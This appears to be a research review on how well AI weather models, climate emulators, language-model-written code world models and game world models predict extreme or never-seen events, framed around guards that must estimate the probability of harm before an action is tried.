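In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Rainfall averaged 60 mm in 12 hours over a box 100 km wide, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two newer AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead.

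A model could succeed here in two ways. It could learn from weaker storms near Dubai and extend the pattern, which the researchers call *extrapolation*. Or it could learn from equally strong storms elsewhere and apply what it learned to Dubai, which they call *translocation*. The training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more, all in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Winds that strong and air that humid had also occurred around Dubai before, but never together in a way that carried so much moisture north.

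To find out which it was, the researchers capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in GraphCast's training data for every similar storm outside the Dubai area. They left the Dubai data unchanged and trained the existing model further on the altered data. Its forecast for the 2024 storm dropped to just over 30 mm. The model still predicted the right wind and pressure patterns, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

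This shows that GraphCast's forecast depended on distant storms. It is weaker evidence that the model could not have extrapolated without them, because the cap replaces real examples with false ones in which a powerful storm produces only moderate rain. Even a model that had learned a general rule for rainfall would learn this false pattern and predict too little rain in Dubai. Deleting the storms and training from scratch would avoid this problem, but the researchers considered it too expensive for GraphCast.

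Other evidence also suggests that extrapolation is hard for these models. For five of the strongest mid-latitude rainstorms of 2020 to 2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast predicted between 30 and 60 mm five days ahead, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Part of the shortfall comes from smoothing. These models learn large-scale patterns more easily than small ones, and a forecast that puts a sharp peak in slightly the wrong place gets a worse training score than one that spreads the rain out.

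*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that a local record may not be unprecedented for a model trained on the whole world, because its training data may include equally extreme events elsewhere. Anyone who wants to hold out a kind of event therefore has to remove it from the training data for every region.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

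In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published a global comparison, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They tested forecasts of later weather that broke local records from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast, FuXi and another AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted too few broken records and underestimated the margins by which records were broken. The error grew with the size of the margin. The researchers concluded that such models are structurally limited in their ability to extrapolate.

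Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute that conclusion. The three AI models give one forecast each, and a model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the best forecast for a certain kind of day is 41°C, with a typical error of 1°C. That forecast is right on average, but at least 2°C too low on days that reach 43°C and at least 3°C too low on days that reach 44°C. The error grows with the margin even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The forecaster's dilemma applies here too, because the researchers had selected days by their outcome.

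Van Velthoven and colleagues tested models that produce many forecasts, and used the share of forecasts that broke a record as the probability of a record. They compared four AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using local monthly records from 1979 to 2021. They scored every case, including those where no record was broken. Theirs is one of the few studies in this field to score the predicted probability of an unprecedented local event.

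Two days ahead, all four AI systems scored better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold. On a score that covers both the chance of a record and its size, they were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat was only 2% to 10%. The AI systems did less well on wind. Three were better than the ensemble at the record boundary, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse two days ahead. In the longer forecasts, two of those three lost their advantage for winds far above the record.

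The researchers also compared the average forecast probability with how often the event happened. In two-day forecasts of heat far beyond the record, the ratio, which should be 1, was 8.3 for the physics-based ensemble and between 0.64 and 2.5 for the AI systems. Errors of this size matter for a guard that works with ratios of probabilities, and an average can also hide larger errors that cancel out. The evidence is limited because only 28 combinations of place and time had heat that extreme, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave.

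Much of the improvement for heat came from giving less probability to records that did not happen, which is a real skill but a different one from predicting a disaster. The temperature results also depended on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the older kind of comparison for 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based model on record-breaking cases when measured against ERA5, but the physics-based model had the smallest errors when measured against ECMWF's operational analyses. For wind, the physics-based model had smaller errors on observed records with either reference.

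Researchers have not settled the question. The results on record heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) agree with those of Van Velthoven and colleagues, but *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) still describes unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation of AI weather models. The records in these comparisons are local, so the models may again have succeeded by learning from similar weather elsewhere.

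### Newer models on 178 cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues also studied tropical cyclones, using three models that produce many forecasts: GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind Google's WeatherNext 2. They compared the models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025.

The clearest improvement was in storm location. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough forecast tracks to score, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability density than the physics-based ensemble did. It was also better at placing the strongest winds and lowest pressures. But FGN and GenCast made peak winds too weak in short and medium-range forecasts, and the spread of their forecasts did not match the real uncertainty. The physics-based ensemble forecast peak winds more accurately.

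The newer models also reproduced part of the link between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between the storms' strongest winds and lowest pressures was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. This is an easier test than the balance equation, because a model can pass it by pairing stronger winds with lower pressures, even if the wind is wrong for a given pressure.

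Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove any storms from training, so their results show how well newer models forecast a kind of storm the models have already seen. The researchers also included only cyclones that had reached hurricane strength. They acknowledge that without cases in which no cyclone formed, they could not check whether the models give the right probability that one will form.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. Its developers removed the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data, and then generated 32 versions of each. Many of the generated storms fell in the removed range. However, the developers gave the model the early rainfall of each missing storm and told it to generate an extreme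 one. The test therefore shows that StormGen can produce such a storm on request, but not how often one should occur.

### How often an unseen extreme should occur

Dam builders need long-run frequencies of extreme weather, rather than forecasts that start from today's atmosphere. These frequencies are usually given as a *return period*, the average time between events of at least a certain size. An event with a return period of 1,000 years has a probability of about 0.001 a year. Climate emulators, neural networks that can simulate decades or centuries of weather with little computation, could in principle generate enough years to count such events. Sun and colleagues warn that this may not work. If an emulator cannot learn strong storms from weak ones, simulating more years adds no reliable information about storms stronger than those in its training data.

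In *LUCIE*, Guan, Arcomano and colleagues (2024) trained an emulator on ten years of ERA5 data and ran it 100 times for 100 years each. The emulator produced extremes beyond those in its training data. But when the researchers compared its return periods with 40 years of ERA5, they found that its extremes were too frequent for most variables, including temperature and wind. Its return periods for rainfall and surface pressure were more accurate. They conclude that getting the right return period for an event absent from training remains an open challenge.

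Another set of simulations, of about the same total length, has a related problem. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) used an emulator called ACE2 to generate 10,560 years of weather for the United States, in order to estimate the extreme rainfall totals that engineers use when designing dams and nuclear power plants. ACE2 produced daily rainfall well above the highest in ERA5. A statistical formula fitted to the 499 wettest days at each place closely matched the emulator's own 1,000-year and 10,000-year rainfall.

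That shows that the formula describes the emulator well, but the emulator could still misrepresent real weather. At 56% of the places, the formula implied that rainfall has a fixed upper limit, while earlier studies had generally found no such limit. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that the earlier studies may have included too many ordinary rainy days. But an emulator that could not produce the worst storms might give the same result, and nobody has 10,000 years of real rainfall records to compare it with.

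A small error in the size of an extreme event can also mean a large error in its probability. In *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025), an emulator's most extreme values were mostly within 10% of those in the climate model it imitated, with larger errors for rarer events. For example, if the probability of exceeding a given rainfall falls tenfold for every extra 20 mm, an emulator that puts the 100 mm storm at 90 mm underestimates the probability of exceeding 100 mm by a factor of about three.

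### A climate with a known answer

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) simulated 50,000 summers with PlaSim, a physics-based climate model simple enough to run for that long, and counted week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest as a reference. They also trained an emulator on 100 years of PlaSim output and used it to simulate another 50,000 summers.

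Rarity alone cannot explain the emulator's error, because its return periods were wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade, which a century of training data would normally include several times. In France, its estimate was right at a return period of about 2,000 years, but only because its curve, which was wrong on both sides of that point, happened to cross the true curve there.

The emulator was still good at predicting which simulations were heading for a heatwave. Lancelin and colleagues used it to guide 400 runs of PlaSim, copying those likely to produce a heatwave and stopping others, much like the splitting method for estimating small probabilities. After correcting for the copying, they accurately estimated return periods of up to 50,000 years, compared with only about 50 years from 400 ordinary runs.

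This works because PlaSim contains the physics that produces the heatwaves. The emulator only directs computing time, and the probability comes from PlaSim. If the simulator also lacked a cause, copying promising runs could not add it.

Researchers could also run the deletion experiment in PlaSim. They could remove every heatwave above some temperature from the training century, train a new emulator, and compare the probability it gives to the missing heatwaves with their frequency in the 50,000 summers. This would combine the deletion used by Sun and colleagues with the reference probability available to Lancelin and colleagues; neither study had both.

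### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

A climate may also be new to an emulator even when most of its values are familiar. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained ocean emulators on a simulated pre-industrial climate and then gave them the winds and surface heating of a simulated climate from 6,000 years ago. The Earth's orbit was different then, which changed the seasons. Nearly all the temperatures and salt levels were within the range of the training data, but their patterns had shifted.

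The emulators reproduced the large-scale pattern of the change near the surface, including the change in the seasons, but underestimated its size. They did not reproduce the slow changes in the deep ocean. Even when longer training reduced the ordinary error, it did not guarantee a better response to the new conditions. The study did not measure return periods, but an emulator that responds too weakly to a change in climate may also misjudge how that change affects the frequency of extremes.

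Subel and Zanna then changed one influence at a time, such as the wind or the heating. The sum of the separate responses was close to the emulator's response when all the influences changed together. Adding responses is adequate when influences act separately, but, like the additive rules in the last section, it would miss the dam overtopping.

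## Rules missing from world models written as programs

The weather experiments withheld strong storms, but the same physical laws governed the storms that remained. A world model that people can read makes it easier to find out what happens when a whole rule is missing. A *code world model* is a world model written as an ordinary computer program, usually by a language model.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model receives a text description of a game and records of games played with random moves. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, update the position after a move and decide when the game is over. Each recorded move becomes a test in which the program must produce the next recorded position. The language model receives the errors and revises the program until it passes every test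 or the budget runs out. A planner then looks ahead by running the program instead of the real game. The study used ten games, four of them invented for it. In nine of the ten, this method did at least as well as letting Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the moves itself.

A planner does as well with an exactly correct program as with the true rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner managing a simulated software project scored 7.5 with either. Random actions scored 3.8. A planner that asked a language model to predict each next state scored 0, but it could look only two steps ahead instead of three.

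But passing the tests only shows that the program agrees with the recorded runs. If a rule acts in a fraction r of runs, the probability that it acts in none of N independent runs is (1−r)^N. When a rule is absent from the record, as erosion was from the dam's, a program without that rule will still pass.

### A rule that matters only in skilled play

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured the harm from such a gap in a chess-like game on a 5×5 board. Under an added rule, the player with more pieces wins if neither side has won when the game reaches its maximum length. This rule decides about 2.5% of games played at random but about half of the games between planners.

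A planner using a version of the game without this rule won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, counting draws as half a win. Two planners with the full rules split their games almost evenly. The incomplete version was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner searched.

GPT-5.4 mini then wrote 20 programs from a description that left the rule out. Nine passed the tests, and their planners won 34.5% of their games. In all nine cases, the rule had not decided any of the sampled games. When the rule had decided a sampled game, the program failed the tests, but GPT-5.4 mini still did not work out the rule, even from many more examples.

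Small games may have few rules that are both rare and important. Aguilar Martín tried six other rules, and every one that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games.

### A cart, a pendulum and two sticky patches

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026) extended the work to continuous motion. In the simplest world, a planner pushes a cart left or right along a track for 80 steps. The reward is up to 0.3 a step at the left end and up to 1.0 at the right end. A wall blocks the way to the right and stops the cart if it hits, so the best plan is to go left.

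The wall's position determines how often random pushing leads to contact. With the wall at position 2, close to the start, 31.7% of random runs touch it, compared with only 0.24% at position 10.

The second world is a pendulum with a hard stop on one side. Gravity keeps random swings low, so contact is rare unless the stop is near the bottom. In the third world, an object moves across a plane with two round patches between it and the larger reward. If a step would end inside a patch, the object stays where it was and loses all its speed.

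Aguilar Martín first removed the barriers from the programs by hand and left everything else exact. The planner tries about 200 action sequences in the program, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats this at every step. Nothing in the program blocks the path to the larger reward, so the planner drives the cart into the wall and keeps pushing until the run ends. This happened in every run, wherever the wall was. With the wall at 8, the planner earned 0.02 on average, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the true rules and 0.53 for random pushing.

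So a collision that occurs in about 1% of random runs occurs in every planned run. The planner searches for the highest predicted reward, and the program's one error makes the right end look reachable. A guard that checked plans with the same program would give a collision a probability of exactly zero and approve every plan.

The harm from a missing rule also depends on the planner. A different search method rarely found the distant reward, so it seldom ran into the wall and lost almost nothing. The wall was still missing from its model, though, and Aguilar Martín points out that such a search can also miss real rewards.

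### The danger formula

Aguilar Martín measures the cost of a program as the reward lost by planning with it, divided by the reward lost by acting at random:

cost = (J<sub>true</sub> − J<sub>program</sub>) / (J<sub>true</sub> − J<sub>random</sub>).

Here J is the average total reward. A cost of 0 means the program is as useful as the true rules, and a cost of 1 means the planner does no better than random actions. For the wall at 8, the cost is (17.77 − 0.02)/(17.77 − 0.53), or 1.03. The excess over 1 means little because a few lucky runs raise the average for random actions. In 86 of 100 paired runs, the planner stuck at the wall scored higher than random actions.

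The *danger* of the whole procedure is the expected harm from the program it puts into use, counting a rejected program as zero. It equals the average harm from accepted programs times the probability of acceptance. Using the average over all programs instead gives the same result only if harm and acceptance are uncorrelated.

Suppose half of the samples lead to a program that has a cost of 1 and always passes, and the other half lead to one that has a cost of 0.4 and always fails. The danger is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. Multiplying the average cost of all programs, 0.7, by the probability of acceptance, 0.5, would give only 0.35.

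For a fixed program, such as the hand-edited one without a wall, the cost is constant. The program passes exactly when none of the N runs touches the wall, so the danger is the cost times (1−r)^N. For the wall at 8, r is 0.0114, so the probability that all 40 runs miss the wall is 0.9886^40, or about 0.63. With a cost of 1.03, the danger is 1.03 × 0.63, or 0.65. Doubling the runs to 80 reduces it to 0.41.

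| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Probability that 40 runs all miss it | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 0.91 | 0.89 |

These figures apply when contacts are missing by chance. If an owner deleted every run with a contact, the program would always pass and the danger would be close to 1 for every wall position.

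Stricter tests don't help, because the program is already exact everywhere except at the wall. Testing on a second set of 40 runs helps only by raising the exponent from 40 to 80. When Aguilar Martín retested 650 programs that had passed on their own samples, 40 failed on a second sample, nearly all because it contained a contact that the program got wrong.

### What the language models wrote

Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini write the programs from 40 random runs and a description of the motion. When the description included the wall, all 40 programs for the cart were correct on the first attempt. When it left the wall out, the result depended on whether the cart had touched the wall in any of the runs.

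With the wall at 8, 20 of 40 separate samples included no contact with it. Every program written from one of those 20 samples left out the wall but still passed the tests, and the planner then drove into the wall, with a cost of 0.999. The pendulum gave the same result. No learner could have done better from those runs alone, because the records would have been identical with or without the wall.

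When the runs did include a contact, the models wrote the rule exactly in 105 of 111 attempts on the cart and the pendulum. One such rule is that a cart about to pass position 8 stops at 8 with zero speed. In the chess-like game, by contrast, examples of the missing rule did not help. Aguilar Martín suggests that a sudden jump in the numbers is easier to learn from than a symbolic rule.

The 111 attempts are not independent, because many used the same random actions. They used 36 distinct sets of actions, and for 30 of those sets, every attempt was exact. Results also varied between model families in a much smaller test. Qwen3-Coder recovered the rule in none of four attempts and Claude Sonnet in two of four.

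Two of the GPT models' six failures were programs with makeshift rules that covered only contacts like those in the sample. One of these programs stopped the cart only if it was within 0.15 of the wall and not moving too fast. The tests rejected both. The other four programs passed the tests even though they included a barrier that does not exist.

### Why the round patches were harder

In the two-dimensional world, none of the 156 attempts produced a program that recovered the rule, although every sample included contacts. These attempts used only 20 distinct sets of random actions, so the true success rate per sample could be as high as about 17%. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models.

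The models' most common mistake was to replace the circle with a straight line and freeze everything beyond it. They did no better with square patches. With a longer prompt and three times the budget, they wrote ellipses and rectangles around the observed contacts, but they still did not write the true region.

The tests caught these mistakes when the sample included contact with a patch. In the 80 attempts with round patches and the ordinary prompt, only four programs passed, all of them wrong and all from samples with no contact at either patch. If the sample includes contacts but the model can't find the rule, it therefore ends up without a usable program.

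Several controls narrow down what the models could not do. When the description stated the whole rule, the models wrote it correctly every time, so they could express a circle in code. When it gave the shape and the centres of the patches but not their radius, GPT-5.4 worked out the exact radius from the data in 20 of 20 attempts, so it could fit a constant. When the description gave only the shape, it failed in all 20 attempts.

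The data often contained enough information to find the circle. A circle with centre (a, b) and radius R satisfies

x² + y² = 2ax + 2by + (R² − a² − b²).

The right-hand side is linear in three unknown numbers, so ordinary least squares can estimate them from points near the edge. Aguilar Martín did this in three lines of code and recovered the centre and radius of the nearer patch to within 0.1 on 12 of the 20 samples. When the runs started from positions around the patch, the contacts covered a wider arc and least squares succeeded on all 20. GPT-5.4 still succeeded on none, whether or not it was told the shape.

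The hard part was therefore finding a rule of the right form in the right place, not calculating a constant once the rest was known. Least squares had an advantage because it assumed a circle. Without that assumption, other shapes also fit the data, including the tightest convex outline around the observed contacts.

### Barriers that do not exist

The four remaining programs were for the pendulum. Each had the real stop and an invented one on the other side, where the sample contained no evidence against it. One invented stop mirrored the real one, and the other three were at the edge of the smaller reward. Three of the four programs also passed a second set of 40 runs and another 100 runs. Aguilar Martín found the invented stops by comparing the programs with the true rules over a grid of positions and speeds.

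Claude Sonnet also wrote mirrored stops for two samples, in essentially identical programs. One program failed because its sample included swings past the invented stop. The other sample had no such swings, so its program passed.

In these cases, the language model added a mechanism from its prior that was not in the data. A second stop was a reasonable guess because many real machines are symmetrical, but it was wrong in this world. If the pendulum had had two stops, the same guess would have correctly predicted an unseen barrier, and the tests would still have passed it.

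However, the invented stops all appeared alongside a real one that the model had seen. The models sometimes extended a known kind of barrier to a new place, but none of the 60 GPT programs written from samples with no contact contained the true barrier.

That result is partly due to the description, which gave exact equations of motion and no hint that anything was missing, so a careful reader could reasonably take it as complete. A fair test of whether a model allows for unseen rules would have to warn the model that the description may omit some rules, just as an owner who filters the dam's record has to disclose the filter.

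### Testing causal rules on new interventions

Programs can also fail when every mechanism was active in training, if the data never showed how some of the inputs combine. Several sets of rules may then fit the data equally well, as with the dam record in which rain and a jammed gate never coincide. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests this with 1,300 problems based on small structural causal models in which each variable is either true or false. A language model receives tables of data from several interventions and must write a logical formula for each variable that has causes. The benchmark then runs the formulas under those interventions and under others that were not in the prompt.

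GPT-5.4 reproduced all the training data in 61% of problems when it knew the order in which the variables influence each other, and in 63% when it did not. It also correctly predicted the result of every new intervention in only 34% of problems when it knew the order, and in 29% when it did not. About half of the answers that fitted the training data perfectly failed on at least one new intervention.

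A search program designed to fit the training data had the same difficulty. With the order given, it fitted the data in 98% of problems but was right on every new intervention in only 60%. So some of the language models' errors come from ambiguous data rather than poor reasoning. Batzoglou added data for 100 of the problems until every formula's inputs had appeared in every relevant combination and no known alternative fitted. Hiding the order still made these problems harder.

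The held-out interventions in ReplaySCM create new combinations but no new rules. When several sets of formulas fit, spreading probability over their predictions would reflect the uncertainty better than a single guess, but the benchmark gives no credit for this because it marks each answer as right or wrong.

### Laws with probabilities

Most of the programs so far predict one outcome for each situation. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces OneLife, which writes probabilistic laws as code. It learns from a single run through a survival game with resources to collect, tools to make and zombies that move partly at random. Each law has a condition for when it applies and an effect that gives probabilities for some part of the next state, such as a zombie's position.

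If several laws apply to the same variable, OneLife multiplies their probabilities, each raised to the power of a learned weight:

p(v) ∝ φ<sub>1</sub>(v)<sup>θ₁</sup> × φ<sub>2</sub>(v)<sup>θ₂</sup> × …

Here φ<sub>i</sub>(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and θ<sub>i</sub> is the law's weight. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of moving right, and no other law applies. At a weight of 1, the predicted chance of moving left stays at 80%, and at a weight of 0.5, it falls to 67%. OneLife chooses the weights that make the observed run most likely, which pushes the weights of wrong laws towards zero.

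Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife gave the true next state a higher probability than several altered states that break the game's rules. It ranked the true state first among 7 to 11 candidates 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing and 10.8% for an earlier way of fitting the weights. It did better than the earlier method in 16 of 23 kinds of situation. The scores measure ranking, so they don't show whether a probability of 0.002 is accurate.

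OneLife would also have trouble with a cause that has never acted, because it proposes a law only when something changes in the recorded run. If erosion never happened in that run, OneLife would not propose a law for it. Multiplying the laws' predictions makes this worse, because if any law with a positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, the product is zero, whatever the other laws predict.

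### A probability from many programs

Averaging over whole programs avoids that veto. Suppose a language model writes many programs that could describe the world, some with extra rules. Each program's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it gives to the recorded data. The probability of harm from an action is then

P(harm | action, data) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> P<sub>i</sub>(harm | action),

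where w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of program i, the weights add up to 1, and P<sub>i</sub> is that program's prediction.

Suppose there is a 10% prior probability of a wall somewhere between positions 0 and 12, with every position equally likely, and the cart never went further right than 5 in any recorded run. Those runs rule out a wall before 5 but not beyond it. That leaves seven-twelfths of the original 10%, or 0.058, for a wall beyond 5, and 0.9 for no wall. The probability that the cart will hit a wall on its way to position 12 is therefore 0.058/(0.058 + 0.9), or about 6%. A single accepted program without a wall would give a probability of zero.

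The hard part is estimating the prior. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) formally treats a language model that writes code as a probability distribution over programs and their results, so we could in principle sample many programs and count how many contain a given rule. But how often a language model writes a rule depends on the prompt and may not match how often such rules occur in the world. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, counting would have given the unseen barrier a probability of 0 out of 60. Counting rare rules also takes many samples, just as counting rare disasters takes many rollouts.

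Asking for the unusual programs directly and assigning their prior probabilities separately may take less computation. ReplaySCM includes a task that tests part of the skill needed to write such programs. The language model receives one causal model that fits the data and has to write a different one that also fits, along with an intervention for which the two predict different outcomes.

Researchers already use distributions over programs for other purposes. In the closest example, *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model proposes programs that might explain another agent's behaviour. The method weights the programs by how well they fit the agent's past actions, then averages the predictions of the most likely ones. This is the calculation above, but it predicts the agent's next action rather than whether the world contains an unseen hazard.

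Other systems use several programs to improve one. Lehrach and colleagues keep a collection of candidate programs to choose which to revise next. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) finds the situations where candidates disagree most and includes them in the prompt for the next revision. *OPINE-World* (2026) records its uncertainty about how actions affect each type of object, and uses this record to decide what to explore and to suggest distinctions that the program lacks. Exploring is a good way to find a missing rule when mistakes do little harm, but a guard must give its estimate before anyone tries the action.

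The cart would be convenient for testing the averaging method. An owner could put a wall in a known share of carts, tell the language model that share, and have it write many programs for each sample of runs without a contact. The calculation that gave 6% above would give the reference answer for each sample, and a proper score could compare the programs' weighted average with that answer.

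## Games with unfamiliar rules

A program that lacks a rule can't apply it until someone rewrites the program, but a neural world model can keep training while it is in use and learn from its errors. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured how many times such a model has to see a new game rule take effect before it can predict what the rule does. They included the case of zero exposures, so the study also shows how well the model predicts a rule that has never taken effect in the game.

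### ARC-AGI-3

The games come from a benchmark by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning competitions for AI systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo the last move. Nothing changes between turns. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels and several rules.

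The designers tried to stop players from relying on what they had learned elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, although they do use basic ideas such as gravity and solid objects. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This check compares whole games, so two games that pass it can still share a rule.

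### Counting exposures

Onoda and colleagues modified 20 of the 25 public games to record which rules act on each move and which objects they change. The resulting system, MechEval, tracks 69 rules across 279 recordings of people playing, each cut off when the player first completes level 2. For example, in one game stepping on a certain tile rotates a key-shaped piece, and in many others a bar shrinks with every move.

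The world model follows the recorded moves and predicts each new frame before seeing it. An *exposure* to a rule is an earlier time the rule acted in the same recording, so at zero exposures the model is predicting the rule's first effect in that game.

Accuracy over the whole frame would be a poor measure, because only about 49 of the 4,096 cells change on an average move. A model that simply copies the previous frame therefore gets 98.8% of the cells right. MechEval scores each rule only on the cells that the rule changes. If a rule changes ten cells and the model predicts eight of them correctly, the accuracy is 80%.

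The researchers count a rule as learned from the first exposure after which accuracy on it, averaged over recordings, stays at or above 80%. They took the idea from studies of human and animal learning. The 80% threshold is a convention, but using 70% or 90% instead hardly changes the number of rules their main model learns.

### What the models learned

That model, WARC, is a neural network with 35 million parameters that predicts the next frame from the last three frames and actions. Onoda and colleagues trained it on recordings of 16 or 17 other games. In a new game, it trains again after every move, using the latest moves and a sample of older ones. They compared it with a copy that did not train during the new game, a copy that skipped the earlier training, and DreamerV3, a well-known world model that also updated during the game. They also tested a simple lookup method that predicted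 each cell from what had followed the same small pattern of cells before.

| Model | Changed cells right at zero exposures | Changed cells right over all exposures | Rules learned | Unchanged cells wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | 3.7% | 69.1% | 81% | 0.11% |
| WARC, frozen | 1.8% | 18.4% | 14% | 0.11% |
| WARC, no earlier training | 3.9% | 35.0% | 49% | 1.15% |
| DreamerV3 | 14.2% | 25.9% | 9% | 3.07% |
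| Lookup | 0.1% | 32.9% | 23% | 0.08% |

WARC learned four in five rules, half of them within about 80 exposures. The figure of 80 understates its speed, because a single late dip in accuracy delays when a rule counts as learned. In the first four exposures, WARC got 41.9% of the changed cells right.

DreamerV3 did best at zero exposures, but it also changed 3.07% of the cells that should have stayed the same, or about 124 cells a move. That is more than twice the number that really change. A model that predicts changes all over the grid will get some of them right by luck. WARC wrongly changed only four or five cells a move.

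Some of the frozen model's success without updates came from rules that were not really new. It got at least 30% of the changed cells right for 17 rules, and 15 of those were counters or direct effects of pressing a key, which occur in many games. Its median accuracy was 32% for counters whose bar had the same form as one in a training game, and 2% for other counters.

WARC learned something more general than a list of past moves. After five to nineteen exposures, it got 92% of the changed cells right when an object repeated an earlier move, 87% when the object made a familiar move from a new position, and 77% when it moved in a new direction. It did worse on clicks, with accuracy falling from 73% for a repeated click to 36% for a click on a new object.

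### Withholding a single rule

WARC might have improved because it was getting used to the game as a whole, such as its colours and layout, rather than because it had seen a particular rule act. To test this, Onoda and colleagues chose one target rule in each of 144 recordings, covering 32 different rules. They based the choice on how often each rule acted, before looking at any predictions. A target had to act at least five times, but in no more than a quarter of the moves.

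The researchers did not train WARC on the moves where the target rule acted, but they still scored its predictions of those moves. WARC made the same number of updates as before and received the same frames as input. Its accuracy on the target rules was 1.2 points below the frozen model's (95% interval from 5.9 points below to 5.3 above) and 42.9 points below that of a WARC trained on those moves. So practice with the rest of the game did not noticeably help WARC predict the target rule.

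This design is close to the holdout that the owner of the dam world needs, and the copy trained on the rule shows that the model could have learned it. It also gives more data than the first occurrence alone, because the target acts many times in a recording and the model never trains on any examples of it.

The separation isn't perfect. Several rules can act on the same move, so removing a move also removes examples of other rules, and accuracy on those rules fell by 3.4 points. WARC's input also still included the frames after each withheld move, which show the target's results. The test result suggests that these frames helped it little.

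Deleting examples from the games' records is less misleading than deleting the erosion years from the dam's record, which makes ordinary years look safer than they are. The games are deterministic, and nearly everything that matters is visible on the grid. A rule acts whenever its condition is met, so deleting the moves where it acts mostly leaves a gap in the record without making the remaining moves look safer than they are.

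### Accuracy at zero exposures

If the first occurrence of a rule destroys the dam, the model's ability to learn from later ones doesn't help. WARC's updates put it 51 points ahead of its frozen copy over all exposures, but only two points ahead at zero exposures.

Training on more games did not help much with this either. In a side experiment with a variant of WARC, Onoda and colleagues increased the number of training games from 2 to 20. After the model had adapted to a new game, the share of frames it predicted with every cell correct rose from 26.8% to 35.3%. Before it adapted, no version got more than 3% of frames completely right. The extra games helped the model learn from new experience but did not remove the need for it. The researchers ran the experiment once, on five test games, and 20 games is a small sample of possible worlds.

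Learning can make an AI's predictions worse when it first encounters a new hazard. Once WARC had learned how an object moves, it predicted that the object would pass straight through a wall the first time one blocked it. At these first blocked moves, WARC correctly left 58% of the cells unchanged, compared with 89% for the frozen model. It caught up after about five blocked moves. An AI guard that had seen a gate open safely many times could likewise predict that it would open safely the first time something was in the way.

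MechEval also leaves out some of the rules that most resemble a catastrophe. The researchers dropped seven rules that usually acted fewer than three times in a recording, because too few later occurrences would remain to measure learning. One sends the player back to the start, and another controls an enemy ball. WARC doesn't train on the move that ends an episode, so it isn't trained to predict a loss. These choices are sensible for a study of learning speed, but someone studying unseen disasters would want to score the first occurrence of each dropped rule.

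### What a low hit rate leaves open

A model can be wrong about what will happen and still give a useful warning. Suppose a tile destroys any piece that lands on it, but no piece has landed on it yet. One model gives the next piece to move there a 30% chance of vanishing, and another gives it a one-in-a-billion chance. MechEval scores only the most probable colour of each cell, so both models score zero on the cells where the piece disappears. A guard using the first model would probably block the move, while a guard using the second would allow it.

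The accuracy of 3.7% therefore doesn't show what probability WARC gave to something harmful. WARC gives each cell a probability distribution over the 16 colours and trains on the logarithmic score. But Onoda and colleagues report no logarithmic score for the first occurrences of rules, no check of calibration and no probability of any harmful event. From the published results, we can't tell whether WARC gave harmful events a probability low enough to worry a guard or spread its uncertainty sensibly.

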